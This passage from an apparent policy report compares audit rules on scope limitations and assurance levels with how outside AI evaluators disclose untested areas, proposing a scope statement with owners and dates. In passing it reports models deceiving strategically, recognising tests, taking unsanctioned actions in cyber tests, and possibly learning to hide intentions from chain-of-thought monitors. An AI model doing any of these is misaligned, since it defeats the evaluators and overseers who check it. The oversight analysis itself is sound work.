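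The numbers are invented, but the lesson for the design is fairly clear. Specialists should keep the right to publish their own conclusions and to go straight to the board. Transluce can already raise concerns directly with OpenAI's committee, and a lead should not be able to take that away. The lead should decide what each reviewer covers but let reviewers choose their own methods. Under ISA 600, the group auditor can direct the component auditors' procedures. That suits accounting, where methods are mature, but AI testing methods are new, and specialists who all tested the same way could miss the same problems.

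Having a lead might also make the specialists careless, and naming each of them beside the claims they tested would help prevent this. The lead could still leave out an inconvenient disagreement. The US rule on other firms' reservations is worth copying here. When a specialist's conclusion is less favourable than the lead's, the lead's report should state the difference and explain how the lead resolved it.

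## Scope limitations, qualified opinions and disclaimers in auditing

An auditor who can't get enough evidence about part of a company has to disclose this in the opinion, using wording largely set by auditing standards. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705) contains the rules and has applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2016. British auditors follow a national edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 705* (2025).

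An audit opinion covers a company's accounts as a whole. Most opinions are unmodified, or clean, meaning the auditor thinks the accounts give a fair picture. The three modified opinions in ISA 705 are the qualified opinion, the adverse opinion and the disclaimer of opinion.

### How an auditor chooses the opinion

The choice depends on three judgements.

1. **Misstatement or missing evidence.** The auditor decides whether the accounts contain an error or whether there is too little evidence to know. If one check is impossible but another settles the same point, no evidence is missing.
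2. **Materiality.** An error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material error gives an unmodified opinion.
3. **Pervasiveness.** A material problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, if it could affect a substantial proportion of them, or if it concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts at all.

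| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the effects of" the matter | Adverse opinion: the accounts "do not present fairly" the company's position |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the possible effects of" the matter | Disclaimer of opinion: "We do not express an opinion" |

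Readers can tell the two kinds of qualified opinion apart by the word "possible". If it appears, the auditor could not check something, and there may be no error.

Auditors call missing evidence a scope limitation, whatever caused it. A fire may have destroyed the records, the company may have hired the auditor too late to see something, or managers may have refused access. The report has to give the reason.

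Several rules stop auditors from softening bad news. They can't write that the accounts are fair "subject to" a problem, because the IAASB doesn't consider the phrase clear or forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't approve individual items in the same report. The report also normally can't include the usual discussion of the most important matters in the audit, since it might reassure readers. But the auditor must still describe any other known problem that would have required a modified opinion.

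### An example with uncounted stock

Suppose a company has assets of £100 million, including £8 million of stock in its warehouse. The auditor treats an error of £1 million or more as material. The company hired the auditor in February, after its financial year ended on 31 December, so the auditor could not watch the year-end stock count.

The auditor first tries another way of checking the year-end stock figure. A count in February finds £7 million of stock. Delivery records show that £5 million of goods have arrived and £6 million have left since the year end, all measured at cost. The year-end stock was therefore £7 million − £5 million + £6 million = £8 million. If the records are reliable, there is no scope limitation and the opinion can be unmodified.

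If the delivery records are missing, the error could easily exceed £1 million, so the problem is material. It mainly affects one item, worth 8% of assets, so the auditor would probably judge that it is not pervasive and give a qualified opinion. A similar case in a guide from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, has the same result.

The 8% slightly understates the problem, because an error in stock also changes profit. If the company reported a pre-tax profit of £6 million and overstated its closing stock by £2 million, a third of that profit would be false. An auditor might reasonably hesitate over whether the problem is pervasive, and ISA 705 sets no percentage threshold for deciding.

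Now suppose that the company also installed a new computer system, which filled its records of £40 million in customer debts with errors. It also owns a £30 million share of a joint venture whose managers refuse to talk to the auditor. The auditor now can't verify £78 million of the £100 million, so the problem is clearly pervasive and the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion. The auditor also changes the opening of the report to say that it was "engaged to audit" the accounts, rather than that it audited them.

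The auditor may have checked the other £22 million, in cash and buildings, very carefully. But the auditor still can't give those items a separate clean opinion, because the company could quote it and leave out the rest of the report.

Very rarely, an auditor disclaims an opinion despite having enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, because the auditor can't work out their combined effect. A lead reviewer would have the same difficulty with several specialist reports that each look sound.

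### When managers impose the limitation

Managers sometimes cause the scope limitation themselves. They may keep the auditor away from the stock count, or forbid letters asking customers or banks to confirm a balance. A bank confirmation was the check that failed at Parmalat. If the auditor has already accepted the job and expects the limitation to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, ISA 705 sets out what to do:

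1. The auditor asks management to lift the limitation.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells those charged with governance, usually the board or its audit committee, and looks for other evidence. If managers forbid letters to customers, for example, the auditor could check which customers paid after the year end.
3. If the evidence is still insufficient and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion.
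4. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where the law and practical circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors that would have led to a modified opinion. The auditor may also have a legal or professional duty to explain the withdrawal to regulators or shareholders. If the audit is nearly complete, the auditor can finish what is possible, publish a disclaimer that explains the limitation, and then withdraw. The auditor must also consider whether the refusal points to fraud.

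Telling the board is probably the most useful step, because a manager who blocks a check must expect the directors to hear about it while they can still overrule the decision. This works less well when all the directors are also managers, and ISA 705 does not require it in that case.

The standard ranks withdrawal ahead of a disclaimer because an auditor shouldn't keep working for managers who obstruct the audit. But the public may learn very little from a resignation if the law doesn't require an explanation. A published disclaimer would often be more informative because it states what the auditor could not see.

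### Why companies fear a modified opinion

Auditors use the same headings and phrases, so an unusual report stands out and readers can notice a problem more easily. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 700* (2026) gives this as a reason for consistency. AI evaluators, by contrast, mostly choose their own words to describe what they did not examine.

Modified opinions are also uncommon. HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's stock exchange, reports in its *Annual Review of Issuers' Reports 2025* (2025) that 94% of listed companies received an unmodified opinion for the 2024 financial year.

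The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion over a breach of accounting rules. Hong Kong's exchange normally suspends trading in a company's shares after a disclaimer or an adverse opinion. The suspension lasts until the company has dealt with the cause, and after 18 months the exchange can remove the company from the main market. The suspension rule applies to financial years starting on or after 1 September 2019.

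HKEX's *Proposal Relating to Listed Issuers with Disclaimer or Adverse Audit Opinion* (2019) explained that disclosure alone had not worked. Auditors had disclaimed an opinion on 43 companies' accounts for 2017. Of these, 19 had received a disclaimer for at least three years running, and three had received one for seven years. Many had promised to fix the problem and then done little.

Lenders also react to modified opinions. In *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting*, Chen, He and colleagues (2016) compared loans made in the year after a modified opinion with loans made after a clean one. The interest margin was on average 0.17 percentage points higher after a modified opinion, or $170,000 a year on a $100 million loan. It was 1.07 points higher after a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business. Loans made after modified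 opinions were also smaller and more likely to require collateral. An opinion modified only because of an accounting change had no effect on the margin.

These were American opinions, and "modified" there includes clean opinions with an added explanation. ISA 705 would not count those, so the figures don't measure the price of a true qualified opinion. Weak companies would also pay more anyway, but the researchers found that going-concern opinions gave lenders additional information about credit risk, so the auditor's words probably account for some of the difference.

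The evidence from share prices is more mixed. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *When Auditors Say 'No,' Does the Market Listen?*, studied China, where auditors can publish qualified opinions over accounting breaches and small investors do most of the trading. A working-paper version, *When auditors say “no”, does the market listen?*, covers 20,434 annual reports from 1995 to 2011. Between ten trading days before the report and two days after it, shares moved as follows relative to the market:

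| Auditor's opinion | Average return relative to the market |
|---|---|
| Clean | +0.25% |
| Modified over accounting or disclosure | −1.98% |
| Modified over doubts about survival | −3.21% |

Much of this fall reflects the companies' poor results. Once the researchers controlled for those results, and for investors reacting to them differently depending on the opinion, neither kind of modified opinion had a significant effect by itself. But bad results hurt the share price more when they came with a modified opinion, which makes sense because poor performance lasted longer at these companies. The shares did not keep falling over the next 12 months, so investors seem to have understood the news quickly.

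The modified opinions were good warnings. Of the 48 companies that the Chinese exchanges delisted for poor performance, 47 had received a modified opinion in their final year.

Studies of other countries have found weaker evidence that share prices react to audit opinions. In the US, Menon and Williams (2010) found large falls in share prices after going-concern opinions, but Myers and colleagues (2015) found no detectable reaction after allowing for other news published at the same time. *Value relevance of audit opinions in an emerging market*, a study of Moroccan companies from 2010 to 2019, found no reaction to modified opinions as a group but some reaction to qualified ones.

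A 2% or 3% fall in share price would hurt a company much less than a trading suspension. A modified opinion therefore probably affects companies mostly through lenders and regulators, whose contracts or rules specify consequences for it.

### Pressure, boilerplate and readers who want a pass

The same consequences give companies a reason to press their auditors for a better opinion. During the Hong Kong consultation, 40% of respondents opposed the suspension rule. Some warned that it would put undue pressure on auditors and encourage companies to shop around for a more lenient auditor. Others feared that auditors would gain too much bargaining power and charge more. Either could happen, depending on how much the auditor needs the client. Hong Kong's audit regulator, the AFRC, still warned in its inspection findings for 2025–26 that commercial pressure must never compromise an auditor's objectivity.

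The suspension rule also makes one judgement more consequential. It applies to disclaimers but not to qualified opinions, so whether a company's shares keep trading may depend on whether the auditor thinks the missing evidence is pervasive. In the stock example, the auditor could have argued for either answer when only the stock was in doubt. In such a case, an auditor under pressure can choose the milder opinion without lying. The Chinese working paper mentions a similar retreat, in which auditors often issued a clean opinion with explanatory notes in place of a qualified one.

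Hong Kong exempted disclaimers that relate solely to going concern from suspension, because a suspension could trigger defaults on a company's loans and make its collapse more likely. This was reasonable, but it left many disclaimers with no quick penalty. For the 2024 financial year, 106 companies received a disclaimer over going concern, and 37 companies had received disclaimers for at least three years. A weak economy could explain much of this, but companies can evidently continue for years with a disclaimer if it has few consequences. In 2025 the exchange began to require quarterly progress reports from companies with going-concern disclaimers.

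Standard wording also tends to become boilerplate. After readers complained about the length and usability of auditors' reports, the FRC consulted on simplifying them, hoping to remove clutter and add useful information. Identical phrases make an unusual report easy to spot but give little detail about the company. ISA 705 handles this trade-off fairly well by standardising the opinion and having the auditor explain the particular problem in a separate section beside it.

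That section helps only people who read it, and many readers check for a clean opinion and stop there. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2018) reported that analysts and regulators had complained that audit reports communicate little because auditors choose between so few opinions.

A clean opinion is weaker evidence than such readers may think. Carson and colleagues (2013) found that about 0.45% of US companies filed for bankruptcy between 2000 and 2010, and that only 60% of these had received a going-concern opinion in the year before. Auditors also gave that opinion to about 16% of the companies that did not go bankrupt. On these figures, a company with a going-concern opinion had about a 1.7% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 0.2% for a company without one, so the opinion is a useful warning. This is a rough test, because going-concern opinions are not meant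 to forecast bankruptcy.

Readers also draw conclusions from what a report omits: Gray and colleagues (2011) found that users of financial statements assumed that if the auditor's report had no going-concern comment, the auditor had done an adequate analysis and found no problem. This is usually a fair assumption in auditing, because the standards require the auditor to consider going concern whether or not it appears in the report. It would be dangerous to assume the same about a review that has no fixed list of required work.

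## What AI evaluators say they did not examine

Unlike auditors, AI evaluators have no set wording for what they couldn't check, so what they disclose about the gaps in their work depends on who is writing and what the developer lets them publish. METR has had the most practice at this. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

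### What METR took on trust

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is unusually open about its methods. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and some data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic ten assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

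METR published the questions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. It wanted to compare those answers with what staff believed, so Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one employee. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview is a weak check on ten assumptions.

One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be too reassuring. The company first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Pressure of this kind could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer would have looked as reliable in print as the other nine, which is a good reason for reviewers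 to state which inputs they accepted without testing.

METR also disclosed that it saw but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic left the figures out of its public report. METR thought that was appropriate, but listed them among the few redactions that were material to its own assessment. Few other AI reviews disclose this much about withheld and unverified evidence.

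METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, the most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

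Five of the 16 participants first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR received only summaries of those conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. It relied instead on its own earlier tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. An auditor would recognise this as checking the same point another way. But evidence from public use is available only after a model is released, so no reviewer could use it to decide beforehand whether the release is safe.

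The review contains several exclusions:

- METR's conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.
- METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.
- It did not look deeply into Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.
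- It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

The last one is easy to miss because METR also wrote that Anthropic had not redacted the review. Both statements are true, since a company can leave a review unredacted and still have kept much of the underlying evidence out of its own report.

METR had very different levels of access for its two most recent reviews. At the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report and call their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but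 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The table compares the three reviews whose terms are clearest.

| | Sabotage, 2025 | Automated research, February 2026 | Misalignment, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 |
| Access | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, calls with staff | Non-public supplement, internal review, survey questions | Internal version of the report only |
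| Time | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Published 20 October 2026; start not stated |
| Subject | Nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe | Whether the model could automate dangerous research | Anthropic's case that misaligned models pose a low risk |
| Taken on trust | Most of the checklist answers; estimates of computing power | Summaries of the talks with five employees | The facts in the internal report |
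| Redactions | Some in Anthropic's report, which METR judged reasonable; none in the review | None in the review; METR did not judge what the report left out | None in the review, although Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| Stated exclusions | Harms other than sabotage, such as help with biological weapons | Mythos Preview, chemical and biological sections, and others listed above | Evidence beyond the internal report |

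In the February review, METR disclosed in one footnote that it had excluded Mythos Preview and in another that it had excluded the weapons sections. A busy director reading the executive summary could still believe that outsiders had checked the whole February report. METR also did not name anybody who would examine the parts it had left out.

METR is more careful about versions. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and promised an update if later changes affected its opinion. METR (2026) took a similar approach to the automated research section and recommended that readers use the original review because it covered the report as Anthropic first sent it. This lets readers see which problems Anthropic fixed only after an outsider raised them.

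### Exclusions in other documents

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists what Apollo tested for each model in a sentence or two. Apollo tested "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. That snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Anthropic worked on the deceptive behaviour of its early snapshots afterwards, so the result doesn't describe the model that customers received. A reassuring result can also stop applying if a developer trains the model further after the test.

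For Claude Opus 4.6, the list records only that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". This is the closest thing in AI to an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, and Apollo deserves credit for not writing something vague instead. The list gives no reason, but Anthropic's system card for the model does. In early tests the model often recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo thought it could learn little without further experiments that would take a long time. An auditor would have to put the reason next to the disclaimer, because a reader might otherwise suspect a dispute over access or money.

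The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during the institute's cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four breaches involving Irregular. It clearly excludes the institute's incident, which Anthropic also plans to assess, and does so near the start, where exclusions belong. But Anthropic named nobody responsible for the second assessment and gave no date for it, so outsiders can't tell whether it is late.

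Developers' own risk reports list exclusions, which someone could go and examine, alongside uncertainties that no reviewer can fully remove. The limitations section on misalignment in Anthropic's August report has four headings, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, so the company's conclusion could be wrong. Listing exclusions with such uncertainties makes the exclusions look unavoidable too.

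Sometimes the biggest exclusion comes from the choice of subjects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the August report left cyber attacks out of its core threats, although he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves. Reviewers who follow the report's structure could review every section well without anybody examining cyber risk.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

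Apollo's embedded work at OpenAI has better terms than most of these reviews. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each report will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and what readers can judge for themselves.

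The rule about what staff tell Apollo is more unusual. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it verifies it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusion.

This resembles a limitation that managers impose on an auditor, such as forbidding the auditor to write to the company's bank, but that limitation stops the auditor from finding something out. OpenAI's refusal would come after Apollo had heard the information, so it would mainly stop the public from finding out. Apollo might be quite sure of its conclusion and still be unable to show why.

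Auditors don't publish most of their evidence either, but a regulator can inspect their files and punish them for a careless opinion. Nobody has that power over AI evaluators, so readers depend more on published evidence, and removing it does more harm.

Audit rules also go further by requiring an auditor to report a refusal to the board. Apollo "can" disclose a refusal, but the terms Mowshowitz quotes don't require it to do so or to tell OpenAI's board. Apollo would probably disclose an important refusal, because its reputation depends on doing so. A requirement would still be safer, because OpenAI could not then ask Apollo to stay quiet as a favour.

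A company's refusal to attest to a statement is worth disclosing because it raises the chance of a problem, but it falls well short of proving one. A formal attestation needs lawyers and creates legal risk, so a company could decline even when the statement is harmless. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the statements in question would embarrass OpenAI, and that it declines to attest to 60% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. A refusal would then raise the chance that a statement is embarrassing from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 25%.

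### When Anthropic has to bring in reviewers

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to work towards regular outside reviews of its risk reports, but it requires one only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". In the second case, the review must be full.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models cross this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A report is significantly redacted if readers of only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief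 executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

The second condition is well designed, because one worried person or body is enough to meet it. The first is weaker because Anthropic itself decides when a model has crossed the threshold, which is one of the conclusions an outsider would most want to check. METR disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That comparison uses a different baseline from the policy's, so it doesn't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it suggests a compulsory review could be close.

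So far Anthropic has mostly done more than its rules require. METR reviewed parts of both the February and the August reports, even though the Trust had not requested a review of the August one when Mowshowitz wrote about it. But Anthropic can stop a voluntary review whenever it becomes inconvenient.

In a full review, at least one outsider has to receive every section of the report. The reviewers must cover:

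- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks;
- how strong its reasoning is;
- any key claims they disagree with, and why;
- what else Anthropic could do to reduce the risks;
- the redactions, including whether the stated reasons are good, whether the balance with public transparency is reasonable, and whether anything removed affects a disagreement.

Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The list is strong, but it doesn't require reviewers to state what they did not examine. A reviewer could answer every point without mentioning that it had tested none of the evidence. Anthropic could fix this by adding an item that requires reviewers to state what they left out.

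The separate annual third-party check covers only procedure. The policy gives no reason for this limit, but the likely one is that few compliance firms employ people who can judge whether a model could automate research. Such a firm can still establish from records whether a report came out on time, whether the board received it and whether the company marked its redactions.

The division makes sense as long as somebody else checks the substance. But the procedural check happens about once a year, while the full external review happens only under the conditions above. Anthropic could therefore pass the procedural check in a year when no outsider had to assess whether its conclusions were true, and a headline that a third party had reviewed its safety policy would still be accurate.

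### STREAM and AEF-1

Evaluators and researchers have begun to write reporting standards. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and began with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under STREAM, a report should explain, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers scored it, how they got the best performance out of the model, and how the results led to the conclusion. The standard comes with a three-page template, which should reduce the work for developers.

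In AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. Before interpreting an evaluation's results, readers need to know whether the evaluator had only an ordinary user's access and whether the developer could veto the report.

STREAM covers the test and AEF-1 covers the evaluator's position, but both mostly concern completed work. A developer could report its biology tests perfectly under STREAM, and its evaluator could meet every condition in AEF-1, even if nobody had tested the version that customers use.

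METR has developed a third convention, for redactions, through its contracts. It can disclose whether a developer used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on what the developer removed. METR's study of four companies included a short form of this disclosure, stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The study also gave the exact dates of the assessment, 16 February to 16 March 2026. Other evaluators could adopt both practices now.

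### A model scope statement

A good scope statement would meet these standards and list the exclusions that somebody has to address. In this invented example, an outside evaluator called Firth Lab has tested a model called Heron for a developer called Calder.

- Question: Can Heron break into a company's network without human help?
- Version: A checkpoint from 11 January 2027. Calder plans to release a later version on 15 February.
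- Access: The model without its cyber safeguards, and its full chain of thought. Firth Lab had no access to staff or internal logs.
- Time: Two testers for 12 working days, from 12 to 27 January.
- Work: 40 tasks with five attempts at each, or 200 runs. Heron completed nine of the tasks at least once.
- Taken on trust: Calder's statement that the checkpoint is as capable as the version it will release.
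- Redactions: Calder removed one paragraph on training methods. Firth Lab's conclusion does not depend on it.

| Not examined | Reason | Could it change the conclusion? | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release version | Calder had not finished it | Yes, if later training added skills | Priya Nair, head of evaluations at Calder | 12 February |
| Tasks that take a skilled person over eight hours | Lack of time | Yes | Tom Okafor, lead tester at Firth Lab | 31 March |
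| Factory equipment connected to company networks | Firth Lab lacks the expertise | Possibly | Lena Voss, chief security officer at Calder | Specialist starts by 5 March |
| Calder's own use of Heron since December | Calder refused access to the logs | Yes | Mark Ellery, chair of Calder's board safety committee | Decision by 10 February |
| One way of accessing Heron, not named here | Naming it now could help attackers | Possibly | Lena Voss | Named by 30 April |

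The owner has to make sure that by the date somebody has either examined the matter or published a decision, with reasons, to go ahead without examining it. The owner doesn't have to run the missing test. Nair, for example, could decide that repeating ten tasks on the release version is enough, but she couldn't let the question lapse.

A board member is responsible for the gap left by the refused logs, because Calder's managers caused it and shouldn't decide whether it matters. Firth Lab is responsible for the gap it caused by running out of time. Firth Lab updates the public page on each deadline, so anyone can see if one is missed. At the start, evaluators would have to negotiate a small budget for this work after the main contract ends.

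Calder can also see that two of the dates fall before Heron's release. If it releases Heron without meeting them, people can hold it responsible for that decision. This is the main advantage over a sentence in a footnote, because the hypothetical product team from earlier in the report could no longer assume that somebody else had checked the new version.

### Objections

Secrecy is the objection with the most evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder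 for others to check. But he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up in AI R&D would give competitors a roadmap.

Confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold evidence, but a much weaker reason not to list what was excluded, because "we did not see the training data" rarely reveals anything about the data. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so a few entries will have to be vague. The board could then receive the full list and the public the vague one, as long as the public version includes the number of entries.

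Disclosing a gap in safeguards before it is fixed can help people exploit it. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. If a reviewer had noticed the gap in January 2026 and published it immediately, the disclosure could have alerted all of them that the filters were off.

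The reviewer should delay publication rather than skip it. The reviewer tells the developer and its board at once and notes in the public statement that something is missing, and full disclosure is due on a set date. Software security researchers have long worked this way with the companies whose flaws they find. The date has to be firm, because a company that could extend it indefinitely could keep the gap secret. A scope statement can also help reviewers find such gaps. Listing every route on which testers had confirmed that the filters were running would have required someone to ask about the feedback platforms.

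Boilerplate is the harder problem in the long run. Once every report needs a list of exclusions, lawyers will write one that fits any model, with statements like "Testing cannot cover all possible uses" that are true but useless. Names and dates make a list harder to copy, since last year's deadline would be out of date in this year's report. Evaluators should also omit any exclusion that couldn't change the conclusion, because forty trivial exclusions would hide the important one.

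A related worry is that honest evaluators will look worse. If Firth Lab lists five exclusions and a rival lists none, a careless reader will trust the rival, and a developer may prefer to hire it. This could well happen while the lists are voluntary. Fixed headings would reduce the problem, because the rival would have to state whether it had examined the release version, long tasks and internal use, and could hide an exclusion only by lying.

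Developers can also object that their release schedules, which are certainly tight, leave no time for any of this. Besides the roughly two weeks that OpenAI reported, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that the longest continuous access another company gave an evaluator before a release was more than three weeks. METR's review of the February section took nine weeks from its official start to publication, more than twice the 30 days Anthropic's policy now allows.

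But a short schedule mostly limits how much reviewers can test. They know what they skipped, and writing it down takes an afternoon at most. Before testing begins, they can list everything the developer's safety claim depends on, then cross off each item as they examine it. If the release date moves up by a week, the remaining items are the scope statement.

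## Limited and reasonable assurance

A list of exclusions shows what a reviewer left out, but not how closely the reviewer examined everything else. Auditors express this as a level of assurance. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the rules for assurance on almost anything except past financial results, including a company's environmental record or its compliance with a law. A reviewer could apply it to a developer's risk report.

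In a reasonable assurance engagement, such as an audit of a listed company's accounts, the reviewer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything has come to their attention that suggests a material error.

Limited assurance still has to be "meaningful", which the standard defines as raising readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. This leaves a wide range, from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore involve very different amounts of work, so the reviewer must summarise what they did.

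### How the work differs

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify where a material error is likely | Identify the risks of material error and assess them |
| The company's controls | Consider how the company prepared the information | Check that the controls are well designed and in place, by doing more than asking staff, and test them if relying on them |
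| Typical evidence | Mostly questions to staff and comparisons of figures | More tests of controls, outside sources and individual items |
| Comparing figures | Check that trends point the right way, perhaps with quarterly data | Look closely enough to reveal a material error, perhaps with monthly data |
| If something looks wrong | Do extra work until the reviewer can tell whether a material error is likely | Revise the risk assessment and change the plan |
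| Form of the conclusion | Nothing came to our attention | In our opinion, the statement is correct |

Suppose Calder, the fictional developer from the model scope statement, claims that none of its 400 cyber test runs in January had internet access. For limited assurance, a reviewer might interview the head of testing, read the setup instructions and look through the network logs of ten runs. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would also find out who checks the isolation before each run, test whether those checks happened, and try to reach the internet from inside the environment.

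Reasonable assurance requires different kinds of work as well as more of it. Anthropic's breaches affected so few runs that a reviewer reading ten logs would almost certainly have missed them. A single attempt to connect from inside the environment might have exposed the fault.

A reviewer who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance isn't allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. The reviewer has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, much as a financial auditor would. Otherwise Calder could refuse to hand over its network logs and still get a clean report at the lower level.

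The standard allows for cases in which a wrong conclusion would do so much harm that only reasonable assurance is meaningful. Catastrophic risk from AI looks like such a case, but most outside reviews of it fall well short of reasonable assurance.

Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. The client and the reviewer agree on specific checks, and the reviewer reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. Calder might ask its evaluator, the fictional Firth Lab, to compare 20 named logs with a list of approved addresses. Firth Lab would report that 19 matched and one contained an unknown address, and readers would have to decide what this meant. In an assurance engagement, the reviewer chooses the procedures and may have to do more work after a finding like this.

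Many AI evaluations resemble agreed-upon procedures, since a developer and an evaluator agree on some tests and publish the scores. Such evaluations are useful, and often there isn't time for more. But readers may mistake good scores for approval of the model.

### The audit risk formula

Auditors use a formula to work out how thorough they need to be:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

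Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises before the company applies any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls then fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. ISAE 3000 lists the same three components but doesn't multiply them.

Suppose inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%. Then there is a 40% chance that an error reaches the auditor. To keep audit risk at 5%, a common textbook target, the auditor can accept a detection risk (the chance of missing an error that reaches them) of 0.05 / 0.4, or 12.5%. With a target of 20%, detection risk can be 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%.

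The 20% figure is only an illustration of limited assurance. The standard sets no number for it and describes the level of assurance as something reviewers can't ordinarily quantify.

The auditor controls only the detection risk, so the other two figures determine how much work is needed. If the auditor has not tested the company's controls and does not rely on them, control risk is set at 100%. To meet the 5% target, detection risk can then be no higher than 6.25%, half the earlier figure.

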